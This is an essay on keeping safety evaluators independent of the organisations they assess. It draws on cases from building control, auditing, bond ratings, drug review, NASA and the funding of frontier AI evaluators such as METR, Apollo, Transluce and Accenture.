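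On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in west London killed 72 people. It spread through combustible cladding fitted during a recent refurbishment. The building control officer for that project worked for the borough council and was not a private inspector whom a developer had chosen for leniency. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (2024) found that the council's building control department had failed in its legal duty to make sure the design complied with building regulations, and bore considerable responsibility for the dangerous state of the building.

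The inquiry's criticism of commercial inspection rested more on the National House Building Council, a large provider of private building control. The council knew that builders were widely using combustible insulation on tall buildings, contrary to official guidance. The inquiry found that the council was unwilling to upset its customers and the wider industry by revealing the scale of the practice. It concluded that commercial pressure conflicts with the regulatory purpose of building control, which prevents a commercial system from serving the public interest. It asked the government to appoint an independent panel to consider whether to bar anyone with a commercial interest from building control, and whether to give the whole job to a national authority.

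Parliament had by then ended the choice for the tallest homes. Since October 2023, the Building Safety Act 2022 has required anyone putting up a residential building of at least 18 metres or seven storeys to apply to a new Building Safety Regulator. Private inspectors of other buildings have had to register with the regulator and follow its rules, but the Act left developers free to choose among them. In February 2025 the government accepted the inquiry's recommendation. It set up the panel under Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had led a review of the building regulations after the fire.

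Taking away developers' choice of regulator can also lead to delays. The new regulator was supposed to decide on plans for new tall buildings within 12 weeks, but many applications took far longer, and builders complained that this was delaying new homes. Some of those applications were poor, and the regulator was short of specialists. But a developer who cannot go elsewhere has to wait, and a regulator without competitors has less reason to hurry.

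### Five ways to appoint an evaluator

| Who chooses | Can the client pick a lenient evaluator? | Can it drop a critical one? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's managers | yes | yes | outsiders have reason to doubt the result |
| A committee of the client's board | only with the committee's consent | only with the committee's consent | the committee depends on managers for information |
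| A regulator | no | no | needs skilled and independent officials |
| A random draw | no | no | may produce the wrong specialist |
| The client, from a vetted panel | within the panel | yes, for another panel member | somebody has to vet the panel |

The case for letting the client choose is mainly practical. The client knows what its product does and which skills the work requires, and it may share more information with an evaluator it trusts. Where evaluation is voluntary, as it mostly is in AI, a company that cannot choose its evaluator may decide not to have one. That is a reason to accept client choice while a field is young, but companies can still shop for a favorable evaluator.

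After the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 made the board audit committees of US-listed companies responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor. Committee members must be independent directors, so the finance chief can no longer dismiss an auditor for questioning the accounts. This suits financial audits because false accounts mislead shareholders, and directors answer to shareholders. It suits safety less well because if a dam collapses or an AI system helps someone build a weapon, most of the victims are outsiders, and shareholders may gain from an earlier launch. A board committee can protect the evaluator from the manager of the project under test, but not from an interest that the whole company shares.

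A regulator can ignore both interests when it chooses the evaluator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank to commission a review by a "skilled person", and since 2013 it has also been able to appoint the reviewer itself. An evaluator appointed by the regulator has to satisfy the regulator to get more work. But officials may know less about the product than the client does. They may also prefer an evaluator who causes the regulator no trouble, particularly if the regulator approved the product earlier.

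When evaluators are assigned at random, nobody can choose one to get the result they want. If the three evaluators in the earlier example always reported 55, 65 and 75 respectively, a random draw would give the true score of 65 on average. Each result would still depend on who was drawn, which is a reason to use more than one evaluator when the stakes are high. An experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat supports random assignment, although it also changed how the auditors were paid. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to rate complex new securities, but the final Dodd–Frank Act called for a study first, and sellers still choose the agencies.

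Choosing an evaluator by random draw is difficult in AI because evaluators are poor substitutes for one another. SecureBio, for example, studies biological risks, so assigning it to look for hidden goals in a model would waste time. The draw has to be limited to organizations with the right skills, and for some subjects there may be only one.

A vetted panel keeps out evaluators who are unqualified or have obvious conflicts of interest. The Financial Conduct Authority has one for its skilled-person reviews, and the firm under review usually picks from it, subject to the regulator's approval. A client choosing from a panel can still look for the most lenient member. To exclude the evaluator who always reports 75, the panel's operator would need results from enough repeated tests to see the pattern.

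The methods work better in combination. An outside body could vet a panel, shortlist the members with the right skills for each job and draw lots if more than one qualifies. The client could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest, such as work for a competitor, but would have to give its reasons in writing. This would cost more than hiring a familiar firm directly, so it makes most sense where a wrong "safe" verdict could do great harm to outsiders.

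### When public bodies should test AI themselves

A government can also do the evaluation itself instead of appointing someone else. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked for the conditions under which governments do this in nine high-risk industries, mostly in the United States. Their cases included aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, approval of medical software and audits of company accounts. For each, they asked who develops the test, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

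Public bodies did more of this work where risks were uncertain, outsiders could be severely harmed, a company's claims were costly to check, and the information was sensitive. They were also more involved where a few companies dominated the market, since there were fewer products to examine. In aviation, public bodies were heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, which are numerous and fairly harmless, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and the government checked only the auditors.

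Stein and colleagues applied this pattern to AI. They recommended that public bodies take part directly in tests that concern critical risks and need access to a model's internal workings or to sensitive information. Private evaluators, under public oversight, could audit a company's management and security and run tests that need only a model's answers. For private work, they suggested a pool of auditors who would be appointed according to their expertise. They expected evaluators to be lenient if the company selects them, so that it selects them again, and to compete on quality if a public body selects them. They added that many publicly appointed auditors still have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also sell consulting.

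The study describes what governments do and does not measure whether it works. It uses public bodies' heavy involvement in aviation to argue that they should test dangerous AI models. That inference assumes that existing arrangements suit their industries, but some may be accidents of history. Some of the study's measures are also rough. For example, its measure of how uncertain a risk is depends partly on the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft. The recommendation seems sensible to the extent that the study's reasoning about incentives is right, but nine cases cannot establish it.

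The main objection is that few public bodies have the skills. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) points out that much of the necessary expertise and data is in the private sector, and that governments tend to be cautious with public money and slow to build specialised teams. Stein and colleagues themselves estimated that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together probably had only a few hundred full-time people working on the safety of the most advanced AI. METR had 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research had 15 to 20.

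Britain's AI Security Institute is evidence that a government can build the capacity to evaluate AI if it pays for it. Brundage and colleagues put its technical staff at more than 100 and its budget at £66 million a year. The American center had far fewer resources. A government without such a team could still contract outside experts to work with its officials. Thurnherr and colleagues thought this would combine specialised knowledge with access to classified information, but make coordination harder. Stein and colleagues considered joint teams of officials, appointed experts and senior people from the AI company. The company's staff would know the model best, but they should not help decide whether it passes.

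Choosing an evaluator takes fewer people than doing the evaluation. An office of a few dozen people could run a panel of evaluators and assign its members, even if the office could not test a model itself. A shortage of evaluators would still limit the office, because it could hardly replace a poor performer if nobody else could do the work.

### How AI developers choose today

AI developers choose their own outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues found that developers took part in outside evaluations voluntarily, under individually negotiated and confidential contracts, and had substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some developers did not disclose who had tested their models. When evaluators work in a developer's offices, the developer may also approve the individual evaluation staff.

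At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators and government institutes. Google DeepMind also used outside evaluators but published less about the arrangements, and Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to obtain independent external evaluations, at least if they can find qualified evaluators. The White House accord likewise leaves each company to hire its own auditor.

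Developers can therefore shop for a lenient evaluator, though this does not show that any of them has buried a bad report. A developer could shop without commissioning three full evaluations, by learning from published work which groups are strict or by giving a critical group a smaller task next time. Because there are so few evaluators, a developer may have little choice for a particular test, which limits shopping but also makes it harder for outsiders to insist on someone else.

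Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has published a first set of standards for such agreements. Common terms would stop a developer from choosing whichever evaluator accepts the least access or the strictest secrecy, but the developer could still sign the same contract with three evaluators and publish only one result. To prevent that, developers would have to register every evaluation before it starts and later account for each one, including any they ended early.

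Companies would also have to explain why they replaced an evaluator. A company listed in the United States must publicly disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one. The old auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. Under a rule like this, Vale would have had to disclose its dispute with Tractebel when it turned to TÜV SÜD. The deadlines the White House set for AI companies in December 2026 cover hiring an auditor but not replacing one.

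## Decide who pays

A client that cannot choose its evaluator but still pays it can haggle over the price, pay late or hint at future work. The best evidence on what happens when clients neither choose nor pay their evaluators comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires an auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for filing a false report.

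The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. The fee was so low that some auditors were probably inventing readings.

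The researchers and the regulator tested a different arrangement on the 473 factories in two regions that had to hire private auditors. They randomly put about half of the factories under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the rest went on hiring auditors as before. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

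Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories that had hired their own auditors, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Under the new rules, such false reports were about 80% less common, at roughly 5% of readings. Both figures come from the same season, so a general improvement over time cannot explain the difference.

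The false readings clustered just under the limit. For dust and soot from boiler chimneys, auditors hired by the factories reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a factory passes without looking suspiciously clean. In the back-checks, only 19% of readings fell in that range, and 59% were above the limit, compared with 7% in the audits. Under the new rules, auditors still reported 39% of readings in that range, compared with 14% in the back-checks, so the reform did not end false reporting.

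Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules. Unlike the gap between experts in court records, this difference appeared within the same firms, so it did not depend on more honest firms taking the new work.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the result, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Honest reports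 probably mattered because the regulator could act on them. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten.

Every factory under the new rules got a randomly drawn auditor, a higher fee and back-checks as well as the central pool, so the results can't be credited to the pool alone. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to depend on one another. If a pool paid but the factory still chose the auditor, the factory could pick a lenient one. If auditors were assigned at random but the fee did not cover the laboratory work, they would have a reason to skip it. Without back-checks, an auditor could take a bribe on top of the pool's fee.

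The trial offers some evidence about the effects of its separate parts. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the comparison group. The timing suggests that this incentive had an effect of its own, though the researchers did not randomise it. Auditors also became more accurate at ordinary factories after a recent back-check. The extra money alone does not explain the results well, since audit firms that earned it still under-reported pollution at the factories that hired them directly. The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the trial could not show whether factories would have agreed to fund it.

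### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

A change in the bond market comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, but its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, 2012) compared S&P's ratings before and after its switch, using Moody's ratings of the same bonds as a benchmark so that changes in the economy or in the bonds themselves would not distort the comparison.

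Among bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's when investors paid S&P. After S&P began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Jiang and colleagues estimate the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up by one category. This lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved an average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

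S&P's ratings rose only where it had most to gain, which is the best reason to blame the conflict of interest. Issuers who pay might also share more information, and some ratings would then rise for good reasons, but that doesn't easily explain why the rise was limited to those cases. The study cannot establish whether S&P was right before the switch or too strict. It also doesn't completely isolate the effect of payment, because the issuer became a customer who could take its business elsewhere.

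The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends charging issuers for ratings, concluding that this gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives despite the possible conflict of interest. Part of its evidence is that, among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, bonds with better ratings still defaulted less often over ten years. But this doesn't rule out inflated ratings, because an agency that rated every bond two grades too high would still put them in the right order.

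Investors are not neutral payers either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those yields but must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so a generous rating helps them too. Changing who pays therefore helps only if the new payer benefits from an accurate report.

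### Fees that fund a regulator

Governments can charge a company for an evaluation without letting it choose the evaluator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done this since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. A drug company pays to have its application reviewed, and the agency keeps the fee whether or not it approves the drug.

But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, including review deadlines. These were originally 12 months for most new drugs and six for the most urgent. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals piled up in the weeks before a deadline. The odds that a drug would later leave the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high if the FDA had approved it in the last two months before its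 deadline as at other times. Such withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. The odds of a later warning of the most serious kind were 4.4 times as high for drugs approved in those two months.

FDA officials disputed the data in a letter to the journal. Carpenter and other colleagues published a new analysis in 2012 and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Neither study was randomised, and reviews of difficult drugs may simply take all the time available. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2008) objected that counting unsafe drugs leaves out the patients who benefit from earlier treatment. They estimated that faster reviews under the Act saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life and led to the loss of at most about 56,000.

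All of this concerns deadlines more than fees. An agency funded entirely by taxes could also rush to meet a deadline, and the fees paid for many more reviewers. But payers who cannot buy a verdict may still negotiate the schedule. If AI developers funded an evaluator through a fee that they had to agree to renew, they could press for a two-week limit on testing without asking for a particular result.

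### Two payers with opposing interests

Since 1980, the Health Effects Institute in Boston has used both government and industry money to fund research on the health effects of air pollution, particularly from vehicles. The US Environmental Protection Agency pays about half of its core budget, and the motor industry pays the rest. The public had reason to doubt studies funded by carmakers, who in turn had reason to doubt studies funded by their regulator.

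Neither sponsor picks the scientists. An independent board governs the institute. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. One committee of scientists selects and oversees the studies. A separate committee, which has no part in choosing the studies, reviews the results and publishes a commentary alongside them. The institute publishes its findings whether or not the sponsors like them, and does not recommend policies.

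Its best-known test came in the late 1990s. Two large American studies had linked fine particles in the air to earlier death, and the Environmental Protection Agency relied on them to justify stricter limits. Industry groups demanded the raw data, which included confidential medical information. The institute had a new team under Daniel Krewski examine the data, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings. Carmakers kept funding the institute even though the result went against their interests.

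The arrangement depends on two payers who want different things and can each expose the other's interference. A fund financed only by AI developers would lack that protection, because developers may all prefer lighter rules even though they compete with one another. The institute's task is also easier than an AI evaluator's, because it studies pollutants over several years and its reports do not decide whether a particular car goes on sale next month.

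### Who funds AI evaluation

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) is a first attempt to trace evaluators' funding. It identifies the evaluator and its funders for every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Developers carried out 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders carried out the other 166 or so. The same few outside groups worked for several developers, and some took money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

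The map includes only what developers and funders disclose, so it omits confidential tests and private donations. A count also gives little idea of depth, because a two-day test and a three-month investigation can each appear as one evaluation. The 68% therefore measures how often developers cite their own work, not how much of the total risk they assess alone.

Outside evaluators disagree about whose money they can safely take. Of the three groups compared here, METR has the strictest rule. It refuses cash from AI companies and donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it would consider gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. METR's income now also includes support from Britain's AI Security Institute and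 a small contract with the European AI Office, which helps enforce EU rules on AI.

Transluce accepts money from developers and their staff but discloses it. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue in 2025, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6%. It had no revenue directly from the companies and, by November 2026, had carried out no paid evaluations, though its policy allows them. The disclosure lets readers see that more than a third of its income came from employees of two companies it might criticise. However, the policy defines a "developer employee" as someone who worked for a developer when they gave the money, so a donor who had left a month earlier with valuable shares would not count.

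Apollo Research prefers to charge for its evaluations. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should develop like larger, established industries, and that evaluators deserve a fair market price until better mechanisms exist. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest.

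Charging makes practical sense because a rich company can afford the work, and an evaluator that charges can hire more people without waiting for a donor. Apollo's rules also block the easiest ways to hide a bribe. But an evaluator paid a fixed fee can still hope for another contract, and in the earlier calculation candour was expensive because of that hope. The auditors whom Gujarat's factories hired gave false readings without a written bonus for doing so.

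An evaluator that refuses cash from developers can still have financial ties to them. METR uses large amounts of free model access, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell and that METR's allowance could be worth millions of dollars, though Gyges does not suspect METR of reselling them. Some free use is unavoidable, because evaluating a model requires running it, and charging METR for this would send donors' money to the developer. Free tokens for other research are closer to a gift, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less research. Publishing the list-price value of all free tokens, separately for evaluations and other research, would let readers judge how much METR depends on each company.

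### Anthropic pays Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff are to attack the newest models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended, and test safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic is funding the work directly. It said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better but did not exist yet.

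Accenture also sells Anthropic's technology. When the two companies expanded their partnership in December 2025, they set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. As a customer and partner, Accenture is a second-party evaluator under the usual definitions, even if its evaluation team works separately from its sales staff.

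Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so it could survive losing Anthropic as a client far more easily than a small nonprofit could. That might protect it, but TÜV SÜD also earned only a small share of its revenue from Vale. The pressure falls on the people who run the Anthropic work, and a damaging report could also hurt their colleagues who sell Claude to other companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole probably meets that standard, but its evaluation unit may not if it has little other work or if its managers' bonuses rise with sales of Claude.

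### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Developers can also influence a test by paying for the questions. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, original mathematics problems. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

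OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and admitted that Epoch should have bargained harder for openness. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was preparing a separate set that OpenAI could not see. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the announced one and, as Epoch pointed out, OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems.

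It was reasonable for OpenAI to pay for difficult questions, which are expensive to write. The payment became a problem because it came with access to the answers and a ban on disclosing the funding. A sponsor can fund a benchmark without either condition if the contract makes the funding public from the first day and leaves the answers with the evaluator.

Money from a competitor raises a different concern. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points to Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard forbids the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator's finances, but it does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. If Anthropic still holds its stake, the standard requires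 Goodfire to disclose it. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it did, the pressure would be towards harsh findings about OpenAI, and readers would need to know about that as much as about pressure towards leniency.

### Donors who own AI shares

Gyges also objects to where METR's philanthropic money comes from. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest source of grants for nonprofit work on AI, and its main funders are investors in Anthropic. It funded the Alignment Research Center, which METR split off from. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut this tie, but traces $10 million of later funding to a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the donors expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

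METR's published funding rules partly address this problem. They bar funding from the companies and their current staff, which stops a developer from paying for a friendly report, either directly or through its executives. METR also names many of its donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the Audacious Project, a funding programme run by the conference organiser TED. Having that many donors could make it easier for METR to manage without one of them.

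But the rules do not exclude investors. METR's list includes Schmidt Sciences and grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and Jaan Tallinn, the Fund's main backer, both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. This does not mean either has tried to influence METR. Still, an early investor may hold shares worth far more than any grant, and could lose more from a damaging report than METR would lose if the grant stopped.

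Bond ratings provide some evidence that such stakes matter. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) examined companies in which Moody's two largest shareholders had also invested. Together they owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Moody's rated these companies' bonds more favourably than S&P did, and the gap grew with the size and length of the investment. The comparison with METR is imperfect because a shareholder in Moody's owns part of the evaluator and shares in its profits, whereas a donor to a nonprofit can only stop giving. Also, many donors to AI safety give because they fear the technology, so they may welcome bad news about it.

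The problem could soon grow. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, and share sales are turning that wealth into cash. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, is about what happens when an AI company's staff become the main source of money for the groups meant to oversee it. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and careers, and many work on AI safety. Curi reported that critics already attack some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism.

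An evaluator that refuses all such money may have trouble replacing it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research's annual revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it drew on its savings to spend $2.9 million. Donors often give several years' money at once, so one bad year doesn't necessarily mean that any of them were displeased. But an evaluator with uneven income has good reason to keep its largest donors happy. Multi-year grants that donors cannot withdraw would reduce this pressure. Evaluators could also publish any large stake that a major donor holds in a company they evaluate. Bak-Coleman criticises the Forum's standard for allowing such stakes to go undisclosed.

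### Levies, pooled funds, endowments and insurers

A pooled fund collects money from several companies and pays the evaluators itself. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That is about $10 million for a company that spends $19 billion, and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and rotate them. Four companies that each spent $100 billion would contribute $200 million a year, as much as Anthropic alone expects to invest each year in its arrangement with Accenture.

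A shared fund would stop a single developer from punishing its evaluator by withholding a fee. It would not stop developers from cutting their contributions together, and each would have an incentive to let the others pay. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money. Because the Forum belongs to the developers, the fund's board would need a majority from outside the industry and control over its own budget from the start.

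A levy legally requires all companies to contribute, including those that would otherwise refuse. Since 2002, companies listed in the United States have had to pay a fee based on their market value to support the board that oversees their auditors. However, a legislature has to create a levy first, and can later cut or abolish it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for publicly funded evaluation institutes that are legally protected from the interests of the companies they test. Levies could fund these institutes without drawing on general taxes. The American experience with drug fees suggests setting the rate for a long period and keeping deadlines out of the negotiations.

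An endowment gives an evaluator the most freedom from annual requests for money, but it requires a large sum at the start. A fund that spends 4% of its assets a year would need $750 million to support an evaluator costing $30 million a year. Matching the £66 million annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute would take £1.65 billion. If the donor gave shares in an AI company, the evaluator would have to sell them quickly, or its income would depend on the companies it was testing. An endowed evaluator could also keep operating for decades despite doing poor work, so it would especially need outside reviews.

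Insurers have a direct interest in accurate results because they pay for accidents. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings. The institute can buy a car from a dealer without the maker's permission, but nobody can buy an unreleased AI model that way. Insurers also care mainly about losses they have agreed to cover. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will offer lower premiums to developers that undergo credible evaluations, but acknowledge that this is difficult because AI risks can be global and systemic, so they also want liability laws that clearly assign responsibility for harm. Such laws would give developers more reason to invest in independent evaluations.

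| Source of money | Can one developer cut it off? | Who else could weaken it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee from the developer | yes | nobody else needs to | hope of the next contract |
| Donations | no, if its staff and investors give little | large donors | uneven income and donors' shareholdings |
| Pooled fund | only its own share | developers acting together | companies that refuse to pay |
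| Levy | no | the legislature | needs a law |
| Endowment | no | trustees or a fall in the markets | very large initial gift |
| Insurers | no | insurers that stop covering AI | uninsurable disasters |

Koivula and Tlaie's model for AI is the German boiler-inspection association that became the first TÜV. More than 20 businessmen founded it after a brewery's boiler exploded in 1865, and its members shared the cost of inspections. Its descendant TÜV SÜD was selling its services to individual clients by the time it certified the dam at Brumadinho, so starting with pooled funding did not permanently protect its independence.

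A levy with a separate body to assign the work comes closest to what succeeded in Gujarat, provided that someone also back-checks the evaluators. Until a law creates such a levy, a developer could do part of this on its own. It could pay three years of fees in advance to an independent trustee, who would hire the evaluator and keep the money for other evaluations if the developer ended the arrangement early. The developer would then save no money by dismissing a critical evaluator, though it could still refuse to give the replacement access.

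## Set reporting lines for evaluators inside the organisation

Employees do most safety evaluation. They earn a salary from the organisation whose work they examine, so no trustee can hold their fee. Their freedom to report bad news therefore depends on who there decides their pay, their next assignment and whether they keep their job.

A safety team can stop a launch if the launch needs its signature and only someone senior to both the team and the project can overrule a refusal. If the team is only advisory, the project manager can record its objection and carry on. But a veto gives little protection if the project manager also hires the team, rates its work, sets its budget and can dismiss its members. The team also needs a way to reach the board without the managers it criticises editing its message.

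In 1970, American nuclear regulators added Appendix B to their rules for power plants. It requires quality-assurance staff to report at a high enough level to be independent of cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. The company chooses the level, so the rule's effect depends on how inspectors enforce it.

### NASA's safety staff before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, where the rubber seals had stiffened in the cold. In a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center the evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in the cold. Marshall's managers objected, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers.

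According to the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the call between NASA and its contractor Thiokol the night before the launch. At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw shuttle hardware development. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency. One of his 20 staff spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

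The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined three bodies that oversaw shuttle safety in *Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control* (1990). Two were internal: NASA's safety, reliability and quality assurance staff and a panel on crew safety. The third was the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967.

Vaughan argued that an organisation's autonomy and its interdependence with its overseer limit what the overseer can do. An outside body has trouble finding out what happens in an organisation that controls its own records and uses its own technical language, so the advisory panel depended on NASA to tell it where to look. Interdependence means that each side needs something from the other, so the overseer tends to negotiate instead of punishing. NASA's internal staff were closer to the information, but they relied on NASA for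 their budgets, posts and careers. NASA could reduce their numbers as the shuttle moved from development into regular flights, and the crew safety panel ceased to exist in 1981.

Vaughan studied a disaster after it happened, so her study cannot show how often similar arrangements worked. But her two concepts explain why moving an evaluator inside an organisation solves one problem and makes another worse.

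### What changed after Challenger and Columbia

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office under an associate administrator who would report directly to the head of NASA and have direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it much of that authority. The safety staff at its field centres still depended on the centres and the shuttle programme for money.

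On 1 February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way back to Earth, again killing seven people. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage during the flight, but managers did not pursue their requests. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, safety representatives attended the relevant meetings but accepted the analysis without challenging it.

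The board blamed the structure more than the individuals. Safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for resources and could not do their own detailed analyses. They could either approve the programme's engineering or argue against it in a meeting where the programme's staff nearly always had more information. The board thought that cost and schedule pressure could easily influence safety staff without anyone intending it.

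The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made two main recommendations about reporting lines. The first was that NASA should set up an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. This authority would be responsible for the technical requirements, be the only body that could grant exceptions to them, decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. The second was that the headquarters safety office should have direct authority over all shuttle safety staff and its own budget to pay them.

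NASA followed the principle more closely than the design. In early 2005 it gave the technical authority to its chief engineer, who appointed specialists with power over particular systems and paid for their work with headquarters funds. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, changed this, and from 2006 the engineering authority ran from the chief engineer through the directors of the field centres, who also supply people and facilities to the projects. Under its current rules, NASA has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, and funds them independently of the programmes. The programme manager still makes most decisions, but a technical authority that disagrees can take the dispute as far as the administrator.

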